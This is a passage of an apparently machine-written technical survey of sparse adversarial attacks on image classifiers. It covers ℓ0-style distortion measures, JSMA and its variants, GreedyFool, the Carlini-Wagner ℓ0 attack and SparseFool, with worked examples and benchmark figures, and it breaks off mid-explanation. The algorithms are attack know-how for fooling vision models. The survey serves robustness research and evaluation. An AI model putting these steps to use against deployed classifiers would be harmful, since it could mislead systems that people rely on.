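# Sparse adversarial attacks on neural networks: from saliency maps to group sparsity and the nuclear norm

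## What a sparse attack is and how its size is measured

A sparse adversarial attack makes a classifier mislabel an image by changing only a small part of it, sometimes no more than a dozen pixels. Many other adversarial attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers use sparse attacks to test how a classifier performs when only a few parts of an image are altered. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) also proposes using them to find the inputs on which a decision depends most.

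An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes the numbers making up an image and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so an attack has to change which logit is highest. A convenient measure of the attack's progress is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. If the image in the example shows a cat, the margin is 1. The classifier is wrong once the margin falls below zero.

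An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where x is the original image and δ is the added perturbation. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) credit Szegedy and co-workers with the first such images against deep networks. Spammers had long used a similar method against mail filters, adding characters to their messages. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its derivatives. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the label or the scores. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as "ship" for a picture of a cat. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong class, which makes it easier.

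Nearly every experiment uses photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet holds about 14 million images, which classifiers typically sort into 1,000 classes at a resolution such as 224 × 224. Many of the attacked classifiers have had adversarial training, a defence in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images.

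### The general problem

An attacker wants a wrong answer and a small perturbation, and the two pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write this as a problem with two objectives: a loss L, which is low when the classifier errs in the desired way, and the size of δ. Pushing the loss further down yields a more confident error at the price of a larger perturbation. In practice an attack has to fold the two objectives into one, and there are three common ways of doing so. With t for the target class and D for whatever measure of distortion the attacker has chosen, they are:

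- **penalty:** minimise L(x + δ, t) + λ·D(δ)
- **budget:** minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to D(δ) ≤ k
- **smallest perturbation:** minimise D(δ) subject to the classifier answering t

In all three, every entry of x + δ must stay within the range of valid pixel values, here 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. Some attacks enforce this at every step, and others clip the result at the end. For an untargeted attack, t can be any class other than the correct one.

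*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023) starts from the penalty form, in which λ is the weight on distortion. The attack fails if λ is too high, because the best solution is then to change nothing, and it makes a needlessly large perturbation if λ is too low. The right value lies in between and differs from image to image. Szegedy and co-workers used a line search to find a similar constant, and *GSE* also searches for λ. The budget form has no λ but needs a limit k set in advance.

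### Four norms

D is usually an ℓp norm. An attack on a five-pixel greyscale image might use the perturbation δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2).

- The ℓ0 count is the number of non-zero entries: 3.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values: 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.6.

Researchers also call ℓ0 a norm, although it is not one, because doubling a perturbation must double its norm, but doubling δ leaves its ℓ0 count at 3.

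The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 3,072 elements in total. It compares turning one black pixel white with shifting every element by 8/255, a common budget for attacks that change the whole image.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 (elements) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
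| Every element shifted by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

The two changes have nearly the same Euclidean length, but the first is a thousand times smaller by the ℓ0 count and about thirty times larger by ℓ∞. A classifier can be robust to one kind of change and vulnerable to the other, so a good score under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ doesn't guarantee robustness to sparse attacks.

### Why the count is hard to minimise

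If an attacker may change 10 of the 1,024 pixels, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose them. A machine that tested a billion sets a second would need about ten million years for a single image, even if it tried only one choice of new colours for each set. Cinà and colleagues note in their paper on σ-zero that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

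Attacks on neural networks usually avoid searches like this by following a gradient, the list of derivatives that gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The count has no such direction, because changing an entry of δ from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves it unchanged. It drops by one only when the entry reaches exactly zero. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent on "loss plus λ times the count" takes the same steps as gradient descent on the loss alone, whatever the value of λ.

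The set of allowed perturbations is also not convex, so many standard optimisation methods lose their guarantees. With a budget of one pixel, for example, one perturbation may change only the first pixel and another only the second, but their average changes both and breaks the budget. The loss adds another difficulty, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and taking a pixel from black to white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks with a pixel budget, shows with a bound that the error in the predicted effect can be as large as the model's local curvature permits.

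Every sparse attack works around these obstacles. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), one of the earliest, ranks inputs by the model's derivatives. Later methods replace the count with a smoother measure or search directly over sets of pixels.

### Counts that look alike

The sizes and success rates reported in papers on sparse attacks are often not comparable. The most common confusion is between pixels and elements, which are the individual channel values of a pixel. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes. In their tests of σ-zero and its competitors, Cinà and colleagues let each attack alter every channel independently and count each changed channel. An attack that turns eight black pixels white therefore changes 8 pixels, or 24 elements. However, 24 changed elements may be spread over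 anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero needed a median of 11 elements, which is between 4 and 11 pixels. Similarly, a budget of k = 24 lets an attacker alter up to 72 elements if k counts pixels, but only 24 if it counts elements.

A pixel count also does not show how the changed pixels are arranged. Nine changed pixels have the same ℓ0 count whether they form a 3 × 3 block or are scattered across the picture. Sadiku and colleagues therefore report two further numbers. The first is the number of clusters, or connected regions of changed pixels, which is 1 for the block and 9 for the scattered pixels. The second is the number of positions at which a small square window, slid over the image, contains any change. Away from the image border, a 3 × 3 window gives 25 positions for the block and 81 for nine well-separated pixels. The sliding window replaces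 an older practice of dividing the image into fixed groups and counting those that contain a change. That count depends on where the boundaries fall, since two neighbouring changed pixels count as two groups if a boundary runs between them and as one otherwise.

Cluster counts can also mislead, since an attack that changes every pixel has exactly one cluster. A low count is informative only if the number of changed pixels is also low. The CIFAR-10 results of Sadiku and colleagues show this problem. FWnucl, an attack that limits a nuclear norm (a sum of singular values, small for matrices of simple structure), averaged 1.99 clusters, against 7.50 for StrAttack, which penalises groups of pixels. But FWnucl changed 460 pixels, or 45 per cent of the image, while StrAttack changed 118.

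### Budgets, success rates and missing failures

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, while a fixed-budget attack looks for any successful perturbation that changes at most k pixels. Suppose the smallest successful perturbation of an image changes 12 pixels. A perfect minimum-norm attack will find a perturbation of that size. A fixed-budget attack will fail with k = 10, and with k = 20 it may well change 20 pixels, because it isn't designed to minimise that number. Comparing the two sizes directly would therefore be unfair to the fixed-budget attack. To compare the attacks at budget k, one can run the minimum-norm attack and count it as successful only on images where its perturbation changes at most k pixels. When Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, they also stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a perturbation within the budget,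 to avoid the extra computation of shrinking it further.

Attack success has two common measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right both without the attack and under it, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and an attack run on those 900 succeeds on 720, the ASR is 80 per cent. Robust accuracy is 18 per cent rather than 20 because the classifier already got 100 images wrong. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy in AttackBench as one minus the ASR. That matches the definition above only if the 100 misclassified images count as successes with a perturbation of size zero, which raises the ASR to 82 per cent.

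Even a carefully measured robust accuracy at one budget can mislead readers about which model is safer. Model A might have 60 per cent robust accuracy at 10 pixels and 10 per cent at 30 pixels, while model B has 50 per cent at 10 and 30 per cent at 30. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. When they moved the budget away from the customary value under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They also observe that the available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations. Without a common standard, papers use different budgets. The σ-zero comparisons use 24, 50 and 100 elements on CIFAR-10, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses 5, 10 or 20 pixels.

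The measurement mistake that most favors weak attacks is averaging the perturbation size over successful attacks only, as many papers do. In a set of ten images, four might require changing at least 10 pixels to fool the network, and the other six at least 50. Attack A finds the smallest perturbation for every image and averages 34 pixels. Attack B succeeds only on the four easy images and changes 15 pixels in each, so its average is less than half of A's even though it does worse on every image.

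Sadiku and colleagues also define their average sizes over successful attacks only, so these need to be read alongside the success rates. On an ImageNet classifier, FWnucl has an average ℓ2 size of 1.81 and StrAttack one of 2.31, but StrAttack succeeded on every image and FWnucl on only 47.4 per cent. The two averages therefore don't show which attack makes smaller changes to the same image. One remedy is to count each failure as infinitely large and report the median. In the example above, the median is then infinite for B and 50 for A. The σ-zero experiments follow this rule. In them, an older attack by Brendel and co-workers broke only 14.7 per cent of the images on one CIFAR-10 model, so its median was infinite. When the same attack started from an image that the model already misclassified, it reached 100 per cent with a median of 16 elements. An average over successes would have hidden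 the failures caused by the original starting point.

### Few pixels, large changes

The ℓ0 count is the same whether a pixel changes slightly or drastically. An attacker trying to change as few pixels as possible will therefore get as much effect as possible from each, usually by giving it an extreme colour. CornerSearch, the black-box attack of Croce and Hein, tries eight colours for every pixel, those in which each channel is fully off or fully on. One of their adversarial images differs from the original in only 0.04 per cent of its pixels, but the altered dots are easy to see.

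The same trade-off appears in the comparisons that Sadiku and colleagues made on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where the attacks that changed fewer pixels made a larger total change. All three untargeted attacks they tested succeeded every time. Their own attack, GSE, changed 42.5 pixels on average, with an ℓ2 size of 0.76. Homotopy-Attack changed 55.3 pixels with a size of 0.64, and SAPF changed 87.3 pixels with a size of 0.41.

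One response is to limit how much each pixel may change. A single limit for the whole image works poorly, because almost any change is visible in a clear sky, while a busy texture can hide much larger ones. Croce and Hein instead measure how much each colour channel varies between a pixel and its immediate neighbours, horizontally and vertically, and set a limit that grows with the smaller of the two variations. The limit is zero in flat regions and along horizontal or vertical edges, so pixels there stay unchanged. They also scale a pixel's channels together, so that it becomes brighter or darker without much change of hue.

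Their illustration shows two attacked versions of one photograph, each with 2.7 per cent of its pixels changed. The changes are obvious under the uniform limit and very hard to find under the local limit, so the pixel count alone does not measure how visible an attack is. However, the attack under the local limit changed far more pixels than the unrestricted attack, which changed 0.04 per cent, and attacks under the local limit succeeded on only 50 to 70 per cent of images for standard models.

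Another response is to control where the changes fall. Croce and Hein compare a sparse attack to dirt on a windscreen or a sticker on a refrigerator. But a sticker changes every pixel in a connected patch, so minimising the number of changed pixels favours scattered specks over sticker-like damage. Sadiku and colleagues therefore look for changes that are grouped, faint and placed on the main object in the picture. They claim that such perturbations are also easier to interpret, and support this with an interpretability score, which measures the share of a perturbation's ℓ2 size that falls on inputs that are important according to the model's derivatives.

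## Choosing pixels from the model's derivatives

An attack can choose a few inputs out of thousands by using the model's derivatives to estimate how much each one matters, then changing those that matter most. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used this idea to build JSMA, a targeted white-box attack that changes two inputs at a time. Each input is a pixel in a greyscale picture or an element in a colour picture.

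"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" illustrates the idea with a two-input toy network that has learned the logical AND. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in that region and close to zero when either input is near 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change has a large effect.

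### The steps of JSMA

Attacks before JSMA differentiated a loss, which gives one derivative per input. JSMA differentiates every output of the network separately. The result is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each class and a column for each input. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image and ten classes it has 7,840 entries. The entry for class j and input i estimates how much the logit Zⱼ rises per unit of increase in xᵢ. For a target class t, JSMA reduces each column to two numbers:

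- aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect of input i on the target class
- bᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

Raising an input helps the attacker if it raises the target class's output and lowers the rest, so JSMA requires aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0. An input that meets both conditions gets the score aᵢ·|bᵢ|, and every other input gets zero. These scores make up the adversarial saliency map. A second map, with both sign conditions reversed, scores the inputs worth lowering.

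In practice JSMA scores pairs of inputs, and one attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. For every pair of available inputs p and q, add up the two effects: α = aₚ + a_q and β = bₚ + b_q. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, take the one with the largest α·|β|.
3. Raise both inputs to the maximum value of 1.
4. Strike both inputs off the list of available ones, since they cannot rise any further.
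5. Stop if the model now answers t, if the number of changed inputs has reached its limit, or if no inputs are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

JSMA never undoes a change, even if a later step makes it unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues also tried changing each pixel by a smaller amount instead of setting it to 1, but the attack then had to alter more pixels.

### Why it searches over pairs

Suppose an image has four inputs with target derivatives a = (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4) and summed derivatives of the other classes b = (−0.4, 0.1, −0.5, −0.1). Scored one at a time, input 1 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and input 4 gets 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Input 2 gets zero because it also lifts the other classes, and input 3 gets zero because it lowers the target. The pairs score as follows:

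| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

JSMA raises inputs 1 and 4. The pair 1 and 3 has the second-highest score, 0.27, although input 3 is useless by itself. Raising input 3 strongly lowers the other classes but also lowers the target class, and raising input 1 makes up for that decrease.

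In the next round, inputs 1 and 4 are at their maximum, which leaves 2 and 3. If the derivatives have stayed the same, 2 and 3 each score zero, so an attack that scores single inputs would have to stop. As a pair they still score 0.04, so JSMA can continue. Papernot and colleagues say they used pairs because very few single pixels met both conditions. Larger groups would loosen the conditions further, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

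### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, which classified 99.41 per cent of the test images correctly. For each of 30,000 images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine other digits, changing at most 112 pixels (14.5 per cent). JSMA succeeded in 97.10 per cent of these 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Including failures, the average was 4.44 per cent. Each attack took less than a second.

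The success rate depended on the target digit, with 1 and 7 hard to produce and 0, 8 and 9 easy. A version of the attack that lowers pixel values instead of raising them succeeded in only 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts, though its successes changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62 per cent). Retraining the network with 18,000 adversarial images added to its data helped only modestly, lowering JSMA's success rate by 7.2 per cent and raising the share of changed pixels by 37.5 per cent.

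In another experiment, they started from a blank image and used JSMA to raise pixels until the network classified it as a given digit. They could clearly recognise 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the resulting images, and took this as a sign that the map finds the inputs relevant to a class. Four recognisable digits out of ten are fairly weak support, because the network also classified the other six images as the intended digits.

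They also tested 349 human viewers, recruited online. The viewers identified 97.4 per cent of unaltered images as digits and named 95.3 per cent correctly. With up to 14.29 per cent of the pixels changed, the figures were about 95 and 90 per cent. Beyond that threshold, viewers named only 71 per cent correctly. A typical JSMA image is well below the threshold, so people still see the original digit when the network classifies it as the target.

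Papernot and colleagues go further and conclude that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. The test does not support this. Viewers only had to say whether the image showed a digit and which one, so someone could see thirty bright specks on a 7 and still call it a 7.

### Logits or probabilities

The derivatives in JSMA can come from the logits or from the softmax probabilities, and the choice changes the attack more than it might seem to. Write Fⱼ for the probability of class j. The probabilities always sum to one, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose together:

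Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ = −∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

Probabilities sum to 1, so bᵢ = −aᵢ. The two sign conditions become a single condition, aᵢ > 0, and the score becomes aᵢ². For a pair it is (aₚ + a_q)², which is largest for the two inputs with the largest target derivatives, so sorting the inputs once finds the best pair without a search over pairs. Logits have no fixed sum, so an input can raise the target and the other classes at the same time, and the second condition excludes such inputs.

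*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) compares the two versions on ordinary networks and on networks with defensive distillation, a defence in which a developer trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that this defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. In the table, each number of changed inputs is an average over successful attacks aimed at the easiest target class for each image.

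| Network and version | MNIST success | MNIST inputs changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, probabilities | 100% | 17.9 | 100% | 15.5 |
| Ordinary, logits | 100% | 52.0 | 100% | 42.2 |
| Distilled, probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6 | 4.5% | 2.9 |
| Distilled, logits | 100% | 37.1 | 100% | 46.8 |

On an ordinary network, attacking the probabilities changes far fewer pixels than attacking the logits. On a distilled network, the attack on the probabilities almost always fails, because distillation pushes them so close to 0 or 1 that their derivatives nearly vanish. The logits keep usable derivatives, so the attack on them still works. The tiny averages in the third row again leave out the failures. On MNIST, the average of 2.6 covers only the one image in a thousand for which the attack succeeded.

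Researchers disagree about which version came first. Papernot and colleagues wrote their formulas with probabilities but used logits in their experiments, because the softmax produced extreme derivatives. Yuan and colleagues therefore credit Carlini and Wagner with the probability version, while Wiyatno and Xu credit them with the logit version. This makes a comparison with "JSMA" hard to interpret unless the authors state which version they ran.

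### The cost of comparing pairs

An image with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the logit version compares all available ones in every round.

| Image | Inputs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, three channels | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, three channels | 268,203 | 36 billion |

The last row uses the image size of Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier. Storing one score for each of its 3.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs as a four-byte number would take 144 gigabytes, and the attack would have to recompute the scores after every two changes. This explains how Papernot and colleagues could call the amount of computation modest while Yuan and colleagues call the method very slow. Carlini and Wagner presented their ℓ0 attack as the first published attack that could make a classifier assign ImageNet images to a chosen wrong class.

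Scoring inputs one at a time would avoid the problem but bring back the strict conditions. Most fixes to JSMA have kept the pairs and improved the score, so the attack changes fewer pixels on small images but is still impractical on large ones.

### Maximal JSMA

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to raise or lower inputs. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to fix either in advance. Wiyatno and Xu first removed the target with a non-targeted version, which uses the mirrored map to lower the model's output for the true class and stops as soon as the model predicts any other class. Their Maximal JSMA also removes the choice of direction. In every round, it scores each pair of inputs for every class and for both raising and lowering, then makes the best change. It also records the direction of earlier changes so that it does not move an input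 back and forth.

With probabilities and full-sized changes, Maximal JSMA altered 14.1 inputs on MNIST, against 17.9 for JSMA. It altered more inputs than JSMA on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images (18.8 against 17.5). The comparison somewhat favors JSMA, because its figures take the best of nine attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, whereas Maximal JSMA runs once. Maximal JSMA is a convenient untargeted attack, but it does not reliably find smaller perturbations.

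Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps of 0.1, with a limit of 0.5 on the total change to any input. On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA then altered 23.3 inputs instead of 17.4, but the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation fell by three quarters, from 2.16 to 0.54. The success rate fell only from 99.9 to 98.4 per cent.

### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

The logit version of JSMA treats all non-target classes alike, including those with no chance of being predicted. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison et al., 2020) illustrates this with an image whose first class has a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01 and the rest zero. The target only has to overtake the first class. Suppose two inputs each raise the target's logit by 1 per unit. Input A also lowers the first class's logit by 0.5, while input B lowers the logit of a zero-probability class by 2. JSMA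 scores A at 0.5 and B at 2, so it picks B, even though only A lowers the first class's logit.

Their weighted version, WJSMA, multiplies each derivative in the sum by the probability of its class. Input A now scores 1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25 and input B scores zero. The weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ)·∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} Fₖ·∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

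WJSMA requires the target derivative to be positive and the weighted sum to be negative. Unlike JSMA's conditions on the unweighted logits, these conditions guarantee that the target's probability rises, at least for a small change.

The formula also connects WJSMA to the version that uses probabilities. The derivative of Fₜ is the right-hand side multiplied by Fₜ. Since Fₜ is the same for every input, the version with probabilities ranks inputs by exactly the right-hand side. WJSMA uses the same two parts but multiplies them instead of subtracting one from the other, so it should recover much of what was lost by using logits.

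Combey and colleagues got results consistent with this when they tested untargeted forms of the attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, changing exactly 1 per cent of the inputs each time. The plain logit version succeeded on 65.9 per cent of the images, the plain probability version on 75.3 per cent, and the weighted logit version on 75.4 per cent.

Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also accounts for how far each input can rise. JSMA raises every chosen input to 1, so an input that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, however large its derivative. TJSMA multiplies each derivative by the input's remaining room, 1 − xᵢ. In the four-input example, suppose that input 1 starts at 0.9, the others start at 0, and the sums b already include the class weights. The effects of input 1 shrink to 0.05 and −0.04. The score of the pair 1 and 4 drops from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.14 = 0.063, so the best choice is now the pair 3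 and 4, whose score is still 0.12.

Combey and colleagues compared the targeted attacks on the test images that their networks classified correctly. They tried all nine wrong classes as targets for each image and let each attack change at most 112 inputs.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST inputs changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
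| WJSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the class weights, and the Taylor term adds a little more. The averages include only successful attacks, which makes JSMA look better than it is.

JSMA's 87 per cent success rate is also well below the 97 per cent in the original paper, which used the same data and limit. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their better-trained network, which classified 99.98 per cent of its training images correctly, compared with 98.93 per cent for the original. When they trained a second, less accurate network, JSMA's success rate rose to 96.7 per cent. The original result therefore depended as much on that particular LeNet as on the attack.

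The ℓ0 attack of Carlini and Wagner is sparser than TJSMA. On 100 CIFAR-10 images it succeeded 99.89 per cent of the time and changed 25 inputs on average. But it took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial versions of one image, while WJSMA and TJSMA took 100 seconds.

In untargeted attacks on 1,000 traffic signs, the difference in sparsity was smaller. A combination of WJSMA and Maximal JSMA succeeded on 99.4 per cent of the images with 15.5 changed inputs. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 97.8 per cent with 13.6 changed inputs, and took about forty times as long. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, like JSMA, do not scale to large images.

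### GreedyFool: add pixels, then remove them

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) computes only the gradient of the margin in each round, instead of the full Jacobian, and ranks pixels individually by the size of this gradient, instead of in pairs. It adds the top pixel to the set of changed pixels (or the top few, if each pixel may change only slightly) and repeats until the classifier misclassifies the image. One gradient takes far less computation than 36 billion comparisons, so the method works on ImageNet.

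In every round, GreedyFool adjusts all the pixels chosen so far in proportion to the latest gradient, whereas JSMA fixes a pixel's value when it selects the pixel. With each change limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale, GreedyFool's adding stage needed 537 pixels on average when it used the full gradient, but 1,149 when it used only the gradient's signs.

A second stage then removes unnecessary pixels from the greedy search's selection. It takes the pixel with the smallest change, restores its original value, and rescales the remaining changes to see whether any version still fools the classifier. If one does, the pixel keeps its original value; otherwise, the attack marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next.

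GreedyFool is also designed to avoid changes people would notice. Croce and Hein had used a fixed rule based on variation between neighbouring pixels. Dong and colleagues instead train one network to decide where to add noise to an image, and another to tell noisy images from clean ones. The first network learns a distortion map, which gives high values to pixels where a change would stand out. GreedyFool multiplies the gradient by a weight taken from this map, which is zero for the 30 per cent of pixels with the highest values, one for the 25 per cent with the lowest, and between zero and one for the rest.

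An ablation on ImageNet, again with a limit of 10, shows the effect of each part. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that Dong and colleagues trained to detect attacked images, for which random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Parts in use | Mean pixels changed | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537 | 75.7% |
| Adding and removal | 427 | 75.4% |
| Adding and distortion map | 607 | 68.5% |
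| All three | 552 | 67.9% |

When the attack runs without the distortion map, removal cuts the number of changed pixels by a fifth, so the greedy search adds many pixels that the attack doesn't need. The map increases the number because it excludes some of the most effective pixels. With all its parts in use, GreedyFool changes more pixels than the adding stage alone, but the changes are harder to detect.

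The limit on each change affects detection more than the map does. With no limit, GreedyFool fooled Inception-v3 by changing a median of 27 pixels, but the detector identified the attacked images with 94 per cent accuracy. With a limit of 2.5, GreedyFool needed a median of 1,121 pixels, and the detector did no better than chance.

GreedyFool was clearly sparser than the other attacks in the comparison. On ImageNet without a limit, SparseFool, which uses an ℓ1 substitute for the pixel count, needed a median of 80.5 pixels, three times as many as GreedyFool. In targeted attacks with a budget of 1,000 pixels, GreedyFool succeeded on 84.9 per cent of the images, compared with 64.2 per cent for PGD₀, a gradient attack that keeps only the largest changes. JSMA was too slow to include.

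On CIFAR-10, where JSMA could be included in the comparison, it changed an average of 18.5 pixels and took 1.19 seconds per image, while GreedyFool changed 6.0 pixels and took 0.11 seconds. Some of the gap in pixels may come from how they are counted, since JSMA selects single elements and GreedyFool's 6 pixels may mean 18 elements. With a budget of 10 pixels, PGD₀ fooled the network on 75.5 per cent of the images, much closer to GreedyFool's 79.3 per cent than JSMA's 42.1 per cent. With a budget of one pixel, PGD₀ did slightly better than GreedyFool.

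Recent comparisons largely omit these attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* mentions JSMA and GreedyFool as early methods but does not test them. It tests a newer relative, GreedyPixel, which ranks the pixels by their gradient on the original image and then changes them one at a time in that order. GreedyPixel never revises this ranking, but the same study finds that gradient rankings can be unreliable and, on some adversarially trained models, reversed.

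## Turning the pixel count into something gradients can minimise

JSMA and GreedyFool build a sparse perturbation by ranking pixels. The attacks in this section use gradient descent on the whole perturbation, although the pixel count has no useful gradient. Some optimise a smoother measure of the perturbation's size that tends to leave few pixels changed. Others let gradient descent change any pixel and then undo most of the changes.

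### Carlini and Wagner: freezing the least useful pixels

The ℓ0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with a perturbation that may touch every pixel and then takes pixels away, whereas JSMA adds them. Each round of the Carlini-Wagner attack runs a targeted ℓ2 attack, which minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(max_{i≠t} Zᵢ − Zₜ, 0)

Here Z stands for the logits of the attacked image and t for the target class. The term weighted by c falls to zero once t has the highest logit. To keep every pixel value valid, the attack writes the attacked image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w. The full procedure is:

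1. Run the ℓ2 attack on the pixels that may still change. Start with c = 0.0001 and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. At the resulting image, compute the gradient g of the logit term and score each pixel by the absolute value of gᵢ·δᵢ.
3. Return the pixel with the lowest score to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

The score estimates how much of the progress towards the target came from pixel i. A pixel that changed by 0.5 where the derivative is 0.01 scores 0.005, while one that changed by 0.1 where the derivative is 0.2 scores 0.02. The attack freezes the first pixel because its score is lower, even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final perturbations changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

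The score estimates the effect of a change that may span much of the pixel range from the derivative at a single point. This is reasonable if the logits change almost linearly between the original and the attacked image. Carlini and Wagner checked this on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found a correlation above 0.9 between the target logit and the position along the line between the two images. Each ℓ2 attack also optimises all remaining pixels again, starting from the previous solution, so it can correct their values but can't bring back a pixel that an earlier round froze.

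The table compares the attack with JSMA on 1,000 images per data set. The JSMA results are for the better of its logit and probability versions. Every attack in the table succeeded on all images.

| Target class | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, JSMA | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 17 | 5.9 | 20 |
| Random | 16 | 45 | 13 | 58 |
| Hardest | 33 | 100 | 24 | 150 |

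Carlini and Wagner's attack changes fewer pixels than JSMA but takes 2 to 10 times as long, compared with an implementation of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. On ImageNet, where JSMA's search over pairs of pixels is impractical, their attack always succeeded against Inception-v3. It changed an average of 48 pixels in untargeted attacks, 410 for a random target and 5,200 (about 6 per cent of the image) for the least likely class.

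Carlini and Wagner also repeated Papernot and colleagues' blank-image experiment. With the stronger attack, none of the ten digits was recognisable, whereas four were with JSMA. The shapes that JSMA produced may therefore reflect its inefficient choice of pixels more than the features the network needs to classify a digit.

### SparseFool: crossing a flat boundary

Another option is to minimise the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes, instead of the count. Suppose the boundary between two classes is a plane with normal vector w. Changing input i by one unit brings the image closer to the plane by an amount proportional to |wᵢ| and adds one unit to the ℓ1 norm, whichever input it is. The smallest perturbation that reaches the plane therefore puts the whole change into the input with the largest |wᵢ|. One large change has a larger ℓ2 norm than several small changes with the same total, so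 minimising the ℓ2 norm spreads the perturbation over many inputs.

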